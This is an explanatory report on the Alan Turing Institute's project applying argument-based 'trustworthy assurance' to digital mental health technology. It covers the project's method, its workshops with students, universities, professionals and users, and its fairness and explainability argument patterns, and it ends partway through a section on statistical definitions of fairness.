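# Trustworthy Assurance of Digital Mental Healthcare: the Alan Turing Institute's project on fair and explainable mental health technology

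## What was the project, and how does its method work?

Trustworthy assurance is a method for showing that a technology meets an ethical goal, such as fairness or respect for privacy. A team writes down the goal, breaks it into more specific claims and attaches evidence to each, so that an outsider can follow the reasoning and dispute it. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, the United Kingdom's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence, developed the method in the early 2020s and applied it to mental health technology. *Trustworthy Assurance of Digital Mental Healthcare* (Burr and Powell, 2022) explains the method, reports on consultations with people who make, regulate, buy and use such technology, and provides two reusable templates, one for fairness and one for explainability.

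### A "culture of distrust"

The project began from what Burr and Powell call a "culture of distrust" around digital mental health technology. Demand for care in the UK had outgrown supply. They cite figures showing that over 60% of children and young people with a diagnosed mental health condition received no care from the National Health Service (NHS), and that the share of 6- to 16-year-olds with a probable disorder rose from 11.6% in 2017 to 17.4% in 2021. Many organisations turned to apps and online services to fill the gap, but some of the people they hoped to reach had good reasons to stay away, such as companies' past mishandling of sensitive data. A scandal at a firm such as Facebook can also damage confidence in charities and public services, because people cannot easily tell which rules apply to which kind of organisation. Legal compliance is not enough either, because poverty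 is a risk factor for worse mental health but is not a protected characteristic under the Equality Act 2010.

Cath Biddle, head of digital at the mental health charity Mind, wrote the foreword and contributed evidence from patients. In 2021 Mind surveyed almost 2,000 people about NHS mental health support by phone or online. About 35% found it difficult to use, 63% would have preferred to meet someone face to face, and 23% said their mental health got worse as a result. But 69% were glad not to travel, and 40% reported shorter waits. The survey shows that reluctance about remote support was common among people who had tried it, but it cannot show how many would have got worse with in-person care.

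Biddle also described gaps in regulation. Kooth, Togetherall and SilverCloud, all large companies that deliver services to the NHS, fell outside registration with the Care Quality Commission, which inspects health providers in England. Many health apps did not meet the legal definition of a medical device, so the medicines regulator did not oversee them. Universities and employers often had no regulator's approval to guide them when choosing an app.

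Burr and Powell do not present their findings as a sociological study, so "culture of distrust" is their diagnosis and not something they measured.

The project team deliberately defined digital mental health technology loosely, as any digital technology that someone designs, develops and deploys to improve or otherwise affect a mental health outcome for a person or group. They tried narrower definitions and abandoned them. They could not define the technology by setting, because hospitals, employers, universities and social media platforms all use these tools. Nor could they define it by type of device, because one smartphone app is a simple mood diary and another uses machine learning to infer things about its user's mental health. They also say they wanted a broad definition so that the method could apply to more products.

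The Alan Turing Institute's *Appendix 2*, an online supplement, describes a range of examples. Wysa is a chatbot that draws on cognitive behavioural techniques. The company ieso built a tool for therapists that labels what they say during a live session and can remind them to set homework. FocusCalm is a headband that measures brain activity and gives the wearer feedback on relaxation. Its maker tested an earlier version on Chinese school pupils during lessons until parents complained.

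### People, partners and money

Christopher Burr led the project. His doctorate was in the philosophy of cognitive science, according to his profile at The Conversation. He and Rosamund Powell both worked in the Turing's Public Policy Programme. The Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub funded the project under grant TAS_PP_00040. The Hub was a research centre based at Southampton, with King's College London and Nottingham as partners. It received £12 million from a £33 million programme run by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national funding body. The term "autonomous systems" covered automated software as well as drones and self-driving cars, so a project on mental health apps could qualify (University of Southampton, *Southampton based hub to lead UK research on Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, 2020).

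The grant ran from July 2021 to June 2022, according to the Alan Turing Institute's *About the Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform*. It was probably small, because it seems to have come from a "pump priming" scheme that the University of Southampton (2021) described in slides from March 2021. The scheme offered awards of £50,000 to £150,000 each, with a June start. The "PP" in the grant number most likely stands for pump priming, and the grant's July start fits the scheme's timing.

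The McPin Foundation, a mental health research charity, facilitated the workshops with people who had used digital mental health technology. Ibrahim Habli and Zoe Porter advised on argument-based assurance. They were from the University of York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme, which researches the safety of autonomous systems. Habli, Porter and Biddle also reviewed the draft. Two anonymous reviewers read it too, but much of the feedback from named reviewers came from people close to the project.

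### From safety cases to ethical assurance

The method comes from safety engineering. In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, regulators expect a company to show that its system is safe enough for a particular use. Companies commonly do this with a safety case, which sets out the argument and the evidence together in writing. "Assurance case" is the broader term, which also covers goals such as security. Argument-based assurance is the general practice of using a structured argument to show others that the evidence justifies a claim about a system.

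In the 1990s, researchers at York devised Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a way of drawing these arguments as diagrams. The top box states a goal, such as that a control system is acceptably safe to operate in a given role. Below it, a "strategy" describes how the argument breaks the goal into smaller ones. Other boxes record context, assumptions and justifications, and the evidence, which GSN calls "solutions", goes at the bottom.

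Burr and Leslie (2021), in *Ethical Assurance*, proposed using the same method for ethical goals. They argued that safety is too narrow a goal, because a power station can run safely and reliably while polluting its surroundings. They conceded that pollution could be counted as a harm, and so as a safety matter, but replied that in practice engineers let their field's technical and legal standards decide what "safety" covers. They made a similar criticism of work on machine learning, where engineers had begun to argue for the interpretability of their models (how far people can understand a model's inner workings) in order to show that the system was safe to operate. This focus on safety leaves out other reasons for wanting to understand a model, such as a patient's informed consent.

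Burr and Leslie also objected that audits and documentation schemes tend to come after the team has made the important decisions. They wanted the team to develop the argument during the project, through a cycle of reflection, action and justification.

The method's name has changed twice. Burr and Leslie called it "ethical assurance", and the 2022 report uses "trustworthy assurance". A follow-on project with the University of York, which began in April 2023 according to York's *Trustworthy Assurance for Autonomous Systems*, used "trustworthy and ethical assurance", now usually shortened to TEA. The Alan Turing Institute has since applied the new name to the 2022 work too, in its case study on the UK government's website, *Applying argument-based assurance to AI-based digital mental health technologies*.

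Burr and Powell dropped GSN's strategies and solutions, along with some of the relationships between elements, because they expected formal notation to put off workshop participants who had never seen an assurance case. Dropping the solutions made little difference, since the Turing version keeps the evidence under another name. The strategies are a greater loss, because they are where an engineer explains how the smaller claims are meant to support the goal. Burr and Leslie's version had a comparable element, the "warrant", but readers of the 2022 version have to work out for themselves how the claims beneath a goal support it. Burr and Powell meant to return to GSN later, and grounding the method more firmly in the notation became one of the aims of the York project.

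### Inside an assurance case

An assurance case in the Turing's format opens with two short descriptions. The system description covers the technology, including any central algorithm, and the context description covers the intended use and the users. The team then states a goal claim, which is the ethical statement it sets out to justify, and uses property claims to specify what the goal means for this system or project. One or more evidential claims support each property claim, and an evidential artefact supports each evidential claim. The artefact is the document or result itself, such as a test report, and the evidential claim is the team's statement of what the artefact shows.

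Burr and Powell illustrate the structure with an argument that fails. A team claims that its app respects users' right to privacy. Its only property claim is that the app follows the principle of data minimisation, collecting no more data than it needs, and its evidential claim is that the app needs no personal data to work. Even if both claims are true, the privacy goal does not follow, because data minimisation is only one part of privacy. The app might still send notifications all day, violating users' reasonable expectation of being left alone. The weakness is in the step from the property claim to the goal, which the team would have had to write out as a strategy in GSN.

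The longer example, also invented, is a betting company that uses machine learning to predict which customers are "problem gamblers". It plans to contact people based on these predictions and wants to be able to explain the predictions. It holds workshops with representative users, who prefer plain language to technical detail but trust a plain explanation more when they know a professional auditor has independently validated it. The company therefore has to satisfy both users and auditors, and its case has a part for each.

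| Element | Content in the gambling case |
|---|---|
| System description | An online gambling platform with an algorithm that classifies users |
| Context description | Open to any verified user over 18 |
| Goal claim | The company can give every user an explanation of how the system predicts problem gambling |
| Property claim about users | Users receive accessible explanations in plain language |
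| Evidential claim | The company developed the explanations with stakeholders in workshops |
| Property claim about auditors | Independent auditors review detailed technical explanations to verify the system's performance |
| Evidential claims | The model uses the k-nearest neighbours algorithm, for the sake of interpretability; auditors receive the predictive features and the accuracy rates for subgroups |

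Auditors need interpretability, which lets them understand how the model works, while users need explainability, the wider ability to provide an explanation they can use.

This case is better than the privacy one, though a determined reviewer could still challenge it. The k-nearest neighbours algorithm classifies a new customer by looking up the most similar customers on record, so an auditor can inspect the comparisons behind a prediction. With dozens of variables, however, it becomes hard to interpret what "similar" means. The workshops show that the company consulted people about its explanations. They don't show whether customers understand the finished product, but the company could test this.

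Burr and Powell expect this kind of challenge. They describe claims as publicly contestable reasons, which succeed only if the people evaluating the case accept them. In another of their examples, the developers of a therapy chatbot for returning soldiers claim it is an accessible alternative for those who do not want to talk to a human therapist. As evidence, they report that a random sample of service members rated one avatar, "Lisa", the most friendly and realistic. A buyer could answer that this evidence is insufficient, or that it is irrelevant because a friendly avatar is not the same as accessible therapy.

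By definition, trustworthy assurance requires an argument, a procedure for building it, and agreed standards for reviewing it. Examples of such standards include the rules on admissible evidence in court and the randomised trial in medicine. Burr and Powell expect digital mental healthcare to develop its own conventions over time, and they point to existing technical standards as a start. Until then, two competent reviewers could reach opposite verdicts on the same case.

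### When the evidence arises

To build a case a team needs to know where its evidence will come from, and for this Burr and Powell use a project lifecycle model. It divides a data project into three stages with twelve activities:

- **Project design:** project planning, problem formulation, data extraction or procurement, and data analysis.
- **Model development:** preprocessing and feature engineering, model selection and training, model testing and validation, and model documentation.
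- **System deployment:** system implementation, user training, system use and monitoring, and model updating or deprovisioning (taking the model out of service).

The diagram is a circle, since a team that retires one system often starts work on the next.

After setting its goal, the betting company works through this map. During project planning, it notes that its user workshops could produce evidence. What it learns in them influences which algorithm it chooses during model selection, and then which features it reports in the model documentation, where the auditors will look. By the time the company draws up the case, its ordinary work has produced most of the evidence, which it then has to collect and arrange. A company that first thought about explanations after launch might have no workshop records and an algorithm that no auditor could follow.

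A team can also use the map to identify evidence it lacks. If an online counselling service buys a speech recognition model that another firm has trained, it depends on that firm for evidence about everything from data procurement to model documentation. Burr and Powell give a harder case in which a healthcare provider wants to add a commercial emotion-detection system to its video consultations. The developers never tested the system on data representative of people who are likely to have mental health problems, so they cannot claim that it works for such patients. Nobody had asked patients whether they would accept the system. The provider would have to say what evidence it requires and set a threshold below which the project should not go ahead.

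### Principles and patterns

The lifecycle model helps with evidence, but a team must still choose its goals. The Turing already had a list of these, the SAFE-D principles: sustainability, fairness, accountability, explainability, and data quality, integrity, protection and privacy. Each principle has "core attributes" that make it easier for a team to check. Sustainability, for example, includes safety, security, robustness, reliability, and accuracy and performance. Explainability includes transparency, interpretability and accessibility.

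Burr and Leslie argue that principles such as fairness are starting points for deliberation and were never meant to dictate an answer. They are replying to a common complaint that such words are too vague to guide an engineer. Respecting autonomy involves different things for a chatbot that teaches children and one that helps to assess people with mental health disorders. Other reasons can also outweigh it, as when a clinician restricts the freedom of a severely ill patient while still respecting that patient's autonomy in the course of treatment. The reply is fair, but it makes the result depend on how well a team deliberates, and a team that deliberates badly can still produce a tidy diagram. Burr and Powell did not assume that the five SAFE-D principles suited mental healthcare. They consulted people in the field partly to find out which principles mattered to them and whether anything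 was missing.

Argument patterns are reusable templates that list the kinds of claim a given goal requires and leave blanks for the particulars. Safety engineers use them to save time and to avoid leaving things out of a case. The report includes an example that F. R. Ward and Habli published in 2020. Its top-level goal is "The {ML Model} is sufficiently {interpretable} in the intended {context}", and a team fills in the words in brackets. To support this goal, the team must show that it used the right interpretability method, so that the explanation is faithful to the model; that interpretations reach the right audience at the right time and in the right setting; and that their format suits that audience.

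Ward and Habli wrote their pattern as experts. Burr and Powell accept expertise and peer review as a valid source of patterns, but they preferred to also build sample cases with the people a technology affects and identify common themes. Patterns made this way may not apply well in other fields. Burr and Leslie had already cautioned that a template for software security in finance will look very different from one for the safety of medical devices. A template for mental health technology therefore needed participants who knew the field through different roles, so the project recruited students, university administrators, regulators, developers, researchers and users.

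## What did students, universities, professionals and users say?

The project team held all its interviews and workshops between January and July 2022. The Alan Turing Institute's *Appendix* on the project's methods gives the numbers.

| Group | Participants | Format | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| University administrators | Staff at 10 universities | One-hour interviews on Zoom | January to March |
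| Students | 25, from 45 applicants | Two six-hour workshops on Zoom | February to March |
| Regulators, policymakers, developers and researchers | 30, from 39 invited | Two linked workshops | May |
| Users and carers | 10 selected for each workshop | One workshop in London, one on Zoom | July |

Most of the administrators ran student welfare or wellbeing services. They came from universities in the top 20 of a Times Higher Education ranking, chosen because they offered a wide range of digital services. The team invited the professionals, partly through existing contacts, and the students volunteered to spend hours discussing the ethics of mental health technology. The McPin Foundation recruited adults who had used such technology or cared for someone who had. Nobody recorded the users' workshops, to make the conversation more comfortable, so those findings are based on notes.

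Groups like these can show what worries people and why, but not how common each worry is. A single participant can raise a problem that no developer had considered. The team also brought regulators, developers and researchers together so that they could hear each other, which left little scope for comparing their views.

The discussions drew on four case studies, all invented but based on real products:

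- an anonymous peer support platform, with an algorithm that looks for signs of risk and alerts trained professionals;
- a phone service that learns to detect problematic use of gambling or social media apps and blocks them for a time;
- a system that analyses a patient's speech and suggests questions or next steps to a psychiatrist;
- a virtual reality system that exposes patients to situations they find difficult, such as social encounters.

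Before asking people which values mattered to them, the team avoided mentioning its own SAFE-D principles.

### How universities came to buy apps

Digital services were already common in universities by then. *Mapping mental health and the UK university sector* (Kotouza, Callard and Garnett, 2021), published the year before the interviews, traced the companies, policies and ideas behind the sector's response to its "mental health crisis". From its data, Burr and Powell counted 61 universities that offered Togetherall, an online peer support community formerly known as Big White Wall. They counted 33 that offered Fika, an app that sells "mental fitness" exercises, and 24 that offered SilverCloud, which provides online therapy programmes. Some universities offered more than one of these services, so adding the figures together would overstate the number of universities.

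Universities also pointed students to apps they had not bought. Of the 24 research universities in the Russell Group, 15 suggested Headspace, nine suggested SAM (Self-help App for the Mind) and eight suggested Calm, according to the Alan Turing Institute's *Applying Trustworthy Assurance*. Linking to an app on a self-help page did not always mean endorsing it. Durham's counselling service told students that it was not affiliated with the providers it listed and did not endorse them.

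The administrators spoke frankly about how some of the contracts came about. One recalled "general panic" in early March as the pandemic arrived. Another said their university had considered Togetherall for a couple of years and then bought it in a hurry. A third had wanted to drop Big White Wall and look at alternatives, but a manager insisted on renewing it as a defensive measure, so that the university could answer any freedom of information request by saying that every student had access to a service. The manager reportedly said this was worth £15,000 and that they "don't care whether it works or not".

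Comparison with other universities added to the pressure. Staff who questioned a purchase were told that the rest of the Russell Group offered the same thing. One administrator said that heads of service privately told each other their students hardly used Togetherall, but that no university wanted to look bad by withdrawing it. This account is secondhand, and the administrator also mentioned that the platform had been through a clinical trial. Usage figures would be better evidence than interviews of how much students use it.

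Vendors emailed constantly. One administrator received at least three app offers a week, and another ignored them all. Those who read the pitches complained that they left out information buyers needed. Counsellors with limited digital skills often judged the apps, and their universities' main criteria were clinical evidence and value for money. Universities generally had data protection under control but were less prepared to examine how an algorithm worked. Sometimes the NHS had bought the service instead, which made it less clear who should check it.

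According to Togetherall's *The trust factor webinar*, the UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, now regulates the company's platform as medical device software, and no other peer support platform in the country has that status. A university buying a rival service still has to do more of the checking itself.

### What a university owes its students

The team wanted to know whether "duty of care" could be the top-level goal of an assurance case, so that a university could ask a vendor to show how its app helped fulfil that duty. AMOSSHE, the association of student services managers, describes the duty roughly as running teaching and pastoral services with ordinary competence and taking reasonable steps to protect students' health, safety and welfare.

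Administrators found this hard to apply. Many thought of it in legal terms, and one imagined having to show a coroner that staff had followed procedure. But the law was little help with difficult decisions, such as whether to step in when an adult student refuses support. One administrator thought universities were moving towards the parental role that schools have. Another said parents expected more of the university than staff did, while students sometimes expected less.

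Staff mentioned consent, evidence-based decisions and the best interests of every student when asked what values the duty of care involved, as well as value for money and avoiding harm to the institution. Students mentioned transparency, anonymity, autonomy, privacy and trust. Burr and Powell see significant overlap between these lists, though inclusivity is the only value that appears in both. An app that alerts staff when a student seems to be at risk would fulfil the duty well if its main purpose is to protect students, but poorly if it is to respect their privacy. "Duty of care" is therefore too vague to be a goal claim until the university has decided what it covers.

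It remains unsettled where a university's role ends and the NHS's begins, which one of the administrators in 2022 called "the million-dollar question". After Natasha Abrahart, a University of Bristol student with known depression and social anxiety, took her own life, her parents went to court. They established that the university had breached the Equality Act by failing to make enough reasonable adjustments, for instance to oral assessments, but not that it owed her a wider duty of care. The case fed a debate about creating such a duty in law. *Infantasising students at risk of suicide*, from the British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy, covered that debate, and Byrom, Dodd and colleagues have examined what such a responsibility might mean. University Alliance (2026), which represents a group of UK universities, told a parliamentary inquiry that it opposed a statutory duty because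 the duty would push universities towards clinical work. It asked instead for clear guidance on the boundary between their role and the NHS's.

### Why staff and students preferred to see a person

Staff and students both wanted digital services to supplement in-person support, but for different reasons. Staff doubted that the products worked, worried about managing risk on the platforms and saw little demand from students. Students said that technology lacks empathy and could deepen isolation. One thought that being given an app implied that a student was not "ill enough" for anything better. Another, who had been to therapy, said that asking for help and turning up in person was useful partly because it was nerve-wracking.

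Burr and Powell group these reasons under "algorithmic aversion", a term for people's reluctance to rely on algorithms. The term fits poorly because much of what the participants objected to had little to do with algorithms. They would probably have had the same complaints about a self-help booklet if a university had offered it in place of a counsellor. The two groups would also need different evidence to be persuaded. A good clinical trial might reassure a head of service, but it would not address a student's concern that the university is using an app to ration appointments.

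Neither students nor staff rejected the technology altogether. Staff saw some use for it with milder problems such as poor sleep and procrastination, and both groups thought it could help students with social anxiety. Students added that it could help people with limited mobility, but pointed out that being at university does not guarantee a laptop, a smartphone or a private room to use them in. Staff did not know who was benefiting. Some thought men used the services more, some thought women did, some saw differences between academic subjects and some saw no pattern.

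Many students did not know what their university offered. Administrators tended to see this as a publicity problem, and one listed the newsletters, social media posts and TikTok messages that students had missed. The students cared more about being told about the drawbacks, including weak evidence of benefit and loss of privacy. One student said that privacy policies mention sharing data with "trusted" organisations without explaining what makes them trusted, and that nobody in a crisis will read the terms and conditions to find out.

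### The values professionals named

At their first workshop (1a), the regulators, policymakers, developers and researchers answered the question "What values and principles matter to you?" The most prominent answers were transparency, privacy and being evidence-based. The team then sorted the answers under the five SAFE-D principles, as described in the Alan Turing Institute's *Co-Designing Trustworthy Assurance*.

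| SAFE-D principle | Some of the values the team placed under it |
|---|---|
| Sustainability | Safety, cost-effectiveness, usefulness, monitoring |
| Fairness | Equity, diversity, compassion, co-design |
| Accountability | Redress, regulation, transparency, honesty |
| Explainability | Clarity, accessibility, transparency, honesty |
| Data quality, integrity, protection and privacy | Confidentiality, control of one's data, usefulness, honesty |

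The team concluded that nearly all the concerns fitted the existing principles. This test was easy to pass, because the people who had adopted the framework did the sorting and could put one value under several principles. Honesty appears under three, yet the team also lists it among the values that do not fit cleanly. The principles were never meant to be mutually exclusive, but most values will fit somewhere in categories this flexible.

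The exceptions were choice, patient choice, self-determination and autonomy, which fitted the framework badly. The general version of SAFE-D places autonomy and informed consent under fairness and explainability, on the reasoning that people can decide for themselves once they have accessible information about an algorithmic decision. But a patient can understand exactly how a therapy app works and still have no alternative to it for two years. Medical ethics has long treated respect for autonomy as a principle in its own right, and the team accepted that its framework needed to address it more fully.

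Most of the professionals prioritised fairness, by which they meant access to services, unequal health outcomes between groups, biased algorithms and a say in design. Regulators and developers also wanted to discuss products' clinical effectiveness, a goal that does not belong to any one of the five principles.

### Two unfinished assurance cases

At the first workshop, participants voted to work on the psychiatrist's decision support system. At the second workshop (1b), they split into two groups. Each group picked an ethical goal and began building an assurance case for it, but neither finished.

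One group chose fair outcomes and set the goal of improving patients' clinical and lifestyle outcomes fairly across all groups. Under this goal it placed two property claims: that the system improves mood across the demographic groups it is meant for, and that it reduces health inequality by serving Black men in the UK. For evidence, the group proposed trial results showing better mood over a set period, training data from the target population, and a developers' review that had found Black men were underserved. It had started to add claims about monitoring who takes up the service, who drops out and what they think of it.

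The two property claims need different evidence. If everybody's mood improves by the same amount, the gap between groups stays the same. A review showing that Black men are underserved establishes a need, but it doesn't show that this tool will meet it. To show that the gap had narrowed, the group would have had to compare outcomes for Black men with outcomes for other patients, before and after the system was introduced. The monitoring claims the group left unfinished might have provided some of this evidence, because a tool can't narrow a gap if the people it is meant for stop using it.

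The other group worried about newly qualified psychiatrists, and its goal was that long-term use of the system would improve their professional judgement. Participants had been discussing automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's recommendation even when one's own judgement would be better, and they thought junior doctors would find it hardest to disagree with the machine. Their case therefore specified that the system would display its confidence in each recommendation and let users report bad ones. A senior colleague would help the trainee evaluate the recommendations and would catch errors the trainee missed. The evidence included psychiatrists' positive assessments of using the system.

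Self-assessment is weak evidence here, since a doctor who relies too much on the system may not notice. A better test would be to take the system away after a year and compare the doctors' diagnoses with those of colleagues who had never used it. Any improvement might be due to the mentoring rather than the system. The Turing team could not decide whether the goal in this case belonged under sustainability or accountability.

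The team attributed the lack of progress to short sessions, unfamiliarity with the method and the difficulty of getting different professions to agree on a goal. It expected more time and practice to solve the first two problems, but thought that some differences between, say, a regulator and a developer would remain. One developer described a related problem that more workshop time would not fix. Once a company hands over its software, how the buyer uses it "can be a bit of a mystery", and some buyers just want a cheap way to tick a box. For example, an assurance case that depends on every trainee having a mentor fails if the hospital doesn't provide one.

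### What users hoped for and feared

The users' workshops were less technical. Participants discussed good and bad uses of digital mental health technology, then judged claims by a fictional development team about one of the case studies. For each claim, they considered whether it reflected an ethical value, whether it reassured or worried them, and what evidence they would want.

Participants saw plenty of benefits. Apps can help people manage their own condition, stay anonymous and open a conversation with a clinician. They can also reach people who live far from a clinic, and might preserve some continuity when staff change. Some participants thought the volume of data could lead to a better understanding of mental health problems. UKAuthority, a news site covering public sector technology, quoted one workshop participant, the mental health advocate Rianna Walcott, who had found her therapist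 through an online service. She still wanted such services to be monitored carefully, because people use technology in different ways.

The harms they listed included targeted advertising, the sale of personal data, stalking by people with false identities, and growing lonelier while talking to a chatbot. The notes record the comment that "Manufactured empathy is not empathy". They also pointed out that a person who stops opening an app may be deeply depressed or may be busy with good things elsewhere, which is useful for any developer who treats time spent in an app as a sign of health. For some people, giving up technology had been part of recovery.

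The users, McPin's facilitators and the Turing team together developed four themes from the discussions. Distrust was the most general, though people rarely rejected the technology outright. They distrusted the companies' motives and wondered whether psychiatrists recommended apps to make their own lives easier. One user had gone without a smartphone for a long time because their parents valued privacy, and had many friends who did not own one for the same reason. But users compared the technology with the care they could get. One had disliked online cognitive behavioural therapy but used it because the waiting list for counselling was two years. Another remarked that some NHS staff were "as bad as chatbots". If a company has misused data before, explaining its app better will not remove the distrust.

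Participants wanted accountability through engagement, with the people a system affects taking part throughout its development. They asked for diverse teams, including neurodivergent members. They did not count a privacy policy as accountability, and several thought companies used privacy policies to deceive. The project team recommended that organisations disclose who took part in assessing a product's risks, what they did about those risks and how someone who comes to harm can seek redress.

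The theme of explanation followed from this. "It is not consent because you are not informed", one participant said. Another wanted to be able to refuse some of an app's terms, since apps usually make people accept all or none. The team recommended that companies explain, in a form that users could find and understand, how they had designed and built a system and what they meant by words such as "well-being". People need explanations to make an informed choice, but the participant with the two-year wait shows why explanations are not enough.

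Fairness came up in every other theme. Users understood it as inclusion and went further than the professionals had, discussing past abuses by researchers and the power that institutions hold over marginalised people. They asked whether a speech-analysing system would cope with dialect, slang and other languages. One argued that systems built around what works for most people exclude minorities by design. Another said that inclusion had to extend beyond legally protected characteristics to class and access to technology. Users also asked whether moving services online would make it harder to see somebody face to face.

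Three of these four themes share their names with SAFE-D principles. The team had not shown users the framework beforehand, but it helped write up the themes, so the analysts may have influenced the labels. The concerns are specific enough to have come from the participants.

### A larger study, and a warmer response

Two years later, the research firm Woodnewton carried out a larger study of some of the same topics for the MHRA and NICE, the body that evaluates treatments for the NHS. *Digital Mental Health Technology* (Humphreys, Gill and colleagues, 2024) reports on focus groups and interviews with 257 people: 184 adults, 63 children and teenagers, and 10 professionals who work with young people. All the adults had some mental health concern, and 117 of them had used an app or other software to help with it.

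This study was also qualitative, and its participants do not represent the public. Woodnewton recruited the adults online, so people without internet access could not take part, and others had to imagine their difficulties. Users in the Turing's study raised digital exclusion repeatedly, but neither study can show how many people it affects.

Like the Turing's participants, Woodnewton's wanted apps to supplement professional care, suspected companies of putting profit before patients and worried about leaks of sensitive data. A sizeable minority opposed the whole idea, and one said it was "insanity to use the thing that's causing the problem as the solution". Cost came up more than it had at the Turing, and some people gave up apps they liked when a free trial ended.

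Participants were nevertheless more positive overall, and a clear majority thought the technology could be useful. Few saw much danger in it. Nobody reported that an app had harmed them, though a few said one had made their symptoms worse until they stopped using it. Some participants from ethnic minorities thought apps might suit people whose communities stigmatise mental illness, because apps are discreet. At the Turing, one user had linked cultural background to avoiding smartphones altogether. These views are compatible, since a person may want to hide their condition from both their relatives and a technology company.

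The products people had in mind probably explain much of the difference. Woodnewton's participants were mostly thinking of mood trackers and meditation apps, while the Turing's case studies involved software that monitors people or advises on their treatment. Humphreys and colleagues found that people worried little about an app replacing an object such as a diary, but much more about one replacing a person. When the researchers showed some groups examples of AI companions, most reacted strongly against them. That fieldwork ended in January 2024, when most participants knew little about AI, and opinions may have changed since.

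Woodnewton also asked participants what would make them trust a product. They wanted the NHS to endorse the best apps and had little confidence in companies regulating themselves. Most said they would delete an app that went wrong, and almost nobody would report it to a regulator. The Turing's users had asked for better explanations and a role in development, while many of Woodnewton's participants would have been content to let an institution they already trusted check the apps.

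## What must a developer show to claim that a technology is fair or explainable?

The claim "this app is fair" is too vague for a regulator, a university or a patient to check. To make such claims checkable, the project produced two argument patterns, one for fairness and one for explainability. Each is a template listing the kinds of claim a developer has to support. The Alan Turing Institute's chapter *Developing Trustworthy Assurance* presents both.

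The NHS already had an assessment form for digital products, the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria. In 2022 it covered clinical safety, data protection, technical security and whether a product worked with other systems. It did not cover whether a product's risks and benefits were shared fairly, or whether patients could get a usable explanation.

### How the team made the patterns

Fairness was an obvious choice after the workshops, but explainability was less so. Participants had raised transparency for different reasons, sometimes to hold companies to account and sometimes to let users give informed consent. Burr and Powell chose explainability because it could cover the most of these concerns.

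The team picked out themes from the workshop records and turned them into the arguments that make up each pattern. Some claims are easy to trace to users' comments. Users had asked "Who holds the purse strings?", and the explainability pattern includes a public statement about funding and conflicts of interest. They had also worried about losing face-to-face care, and the fairness pattern includes a claim that people can still get a non-digital service.

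For explainability, the team also drew on *Explaining Decisions Made with AI*, guidance that the Turing had written with the Information Commissioner's Office (the UK's data protection regulator), and on Ward and Habli's interpretability pattern.

Participants supplied the concerns behind the patterns, and the team decided how to turn them into claims, so Burr and Powell are only partly right to describe the patterns as co-designed. They do not mention any stage at which participants reviewed the finished patterns, and neither does the Alan Turing Institute's detailed appendix on the project's methods. The reviewers of the draft report presumably saw the patterns, and one reviewer was Habli, whose earlier work was a source for the explainability pattern.

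Neither of the two unfinished cases from the professionals' workshop was about explainability, so nobody had tried to build a case for that goal before the team wrote the pattern for it.

### Avoiding harm and doing good

Burr and Powell start from the idea that a fair technology distributes its risks and benefits equally among the groups it affects. An app that is less accurate for people over 30 than for people aged 18 to 30 is unfair to the older group.

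They then distinguish negative duties not to harm people from positive duties to benefit them. A company could fulfil its negative duties with an app that neither harms nor helps anyone.

Burr and Powell's legal example is the Public Sector Equality Duty, which sets three objectives for public authorities. The first is to eliminate discrimination, harassment and victimisation, which is largely a negative duty. The second is to advance equality of opportunity between people who share a protected characteristic, such as race or disability, and people who do not, and the third is to foster good relations between these groups. The second and third require an authority to do something useful as well as avoid doing wrong. Burr and Powell accept that other readers may see all three as positive duties, because protecting people from a known risk also takes action.

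Private companies must not discriminate, but the wider equality duty does not generally apply to them. A company that follows the fairness pattern therefore commits to more than the law requires.

Positive duties raise the question of whom to help first. The pattern gives weight to the worst off, an approach philosophers call prioritarian. In mental health, these might include people who are homeless, in debt or leaving the care system. Giving them priority can conflict with equal distribution, because a service designed for people who sleep rough, for example, deliberately gives most of its benefit to one group. Burr and Powell include both ideas in the pattern but do not rank them, so a team has to decide which matters more for its product.

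### The four arguments for fairness

The goal claim is that using the system in its intended context promotes fair outcomes and has equitable impacts that fit the goals of the people affected. A team fills in the system, the context and the stakeholders. Safety cases usually describe the system and context, and Burr and Powell added stakeholders so that teams would also consider people who never use the product. This addition is useful because, as *Fair by design* (Kaas, Burr and colleagues, 2024) points out, most work on fair AI considers only the person who receives a prediction and neglects others, such as the clinicians who have to work with it.

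Four arguments support the goal.

**Bias mitigation.** The team claims that it has identified, evaluated and mitigated the relevant biases. It lists the biases it addressed, shows that its response was proportionate to the risk, and explains why it did not address any others. There are too many possible biases for the pattern to name them all, so stakeholders have to judge whether the team's list, which will omit any bias that nobody noticed, is long enough.

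A claim of **non-exclusion** means that the system does not create unfair forms of digital exclusion. Everyone concerned must be able to use it, and those who need a non-digital service must still have one. Better interface design is sometimes enough, but in a public health service the team must also consider whether some patients will get a good digital service while others get a worse one. A developer alone can't guarantee non-exclusion, because the hospital or university that buys an app decides how many counsellors to keep.

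**Non-discrimination.** The team claims that the system neither worsens existing discrimination nor creates new kinds. To support this claim, the team must show that it understands the discrimination and health inequalities that already exist where people will use the system, and that it assessed the risk of discriminatory harm during design. It must also show that its use of data does not perpetuate stigma, and that the model performs without discrimination across subgroups that stakeholders helped define. The team must justify its statistical definition of fairness.

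The argument for **equitable impact** contains most of the positive duties. The system should improve mental health outcomes for the most vulnerable or disadvantaged, support people's own decisions and avoid making them dependent on it in ways that limit what they can do. The benefits also have to last. Burr and Powell warn of problems that a trial lasting a few weeks would miss: habit-forming prompts may stop working, harms can build up over time, and an app may attract users with a free service and then force them to subscribe.

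The pattern also includes claims that transparent data governance secures accountability and consent, and that the system's purpose is acceptable to everyone affected. Taken literally, the second claim is almost impossible to support, since some people object to digital mental healthcare altogether.

"Improved outcomes" is a difficult claim because recovery means different things to different people, even though they mostly agree on which outcomes are bad, such as suicide and chronic stress. Burr and Powell give the example of a patient with depression who understands the options and declines treatment because the condition is part of their identity. A team that measures success only by symptom scores will count this patient as a failure, although the system may have supported the kind of autonomous decision that the pattern calls for. Burr and Powell also expect teams to adjust the claim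 about autonomy for conditions that limit it, such as severe psychosis. They present the pattern as a starting point, so a team that supports every claim in it still hasn't proved that its product is fair.

### An invented example: a screening tool

The claims about statistics are the easiest to test with numbers, but fairness has several statistical definitions. Kaas and colleagues describe two. Statistical parity means that the system gives a certain result, such as a loan approval, at the same rate in each group. Predictive equality means that the false positive rate, the share of people who should get a negative result but get a positive one, is the same in each group. A third definition, often called equal opportunity, requires the system to find the same share of the people it is looking for in each group.

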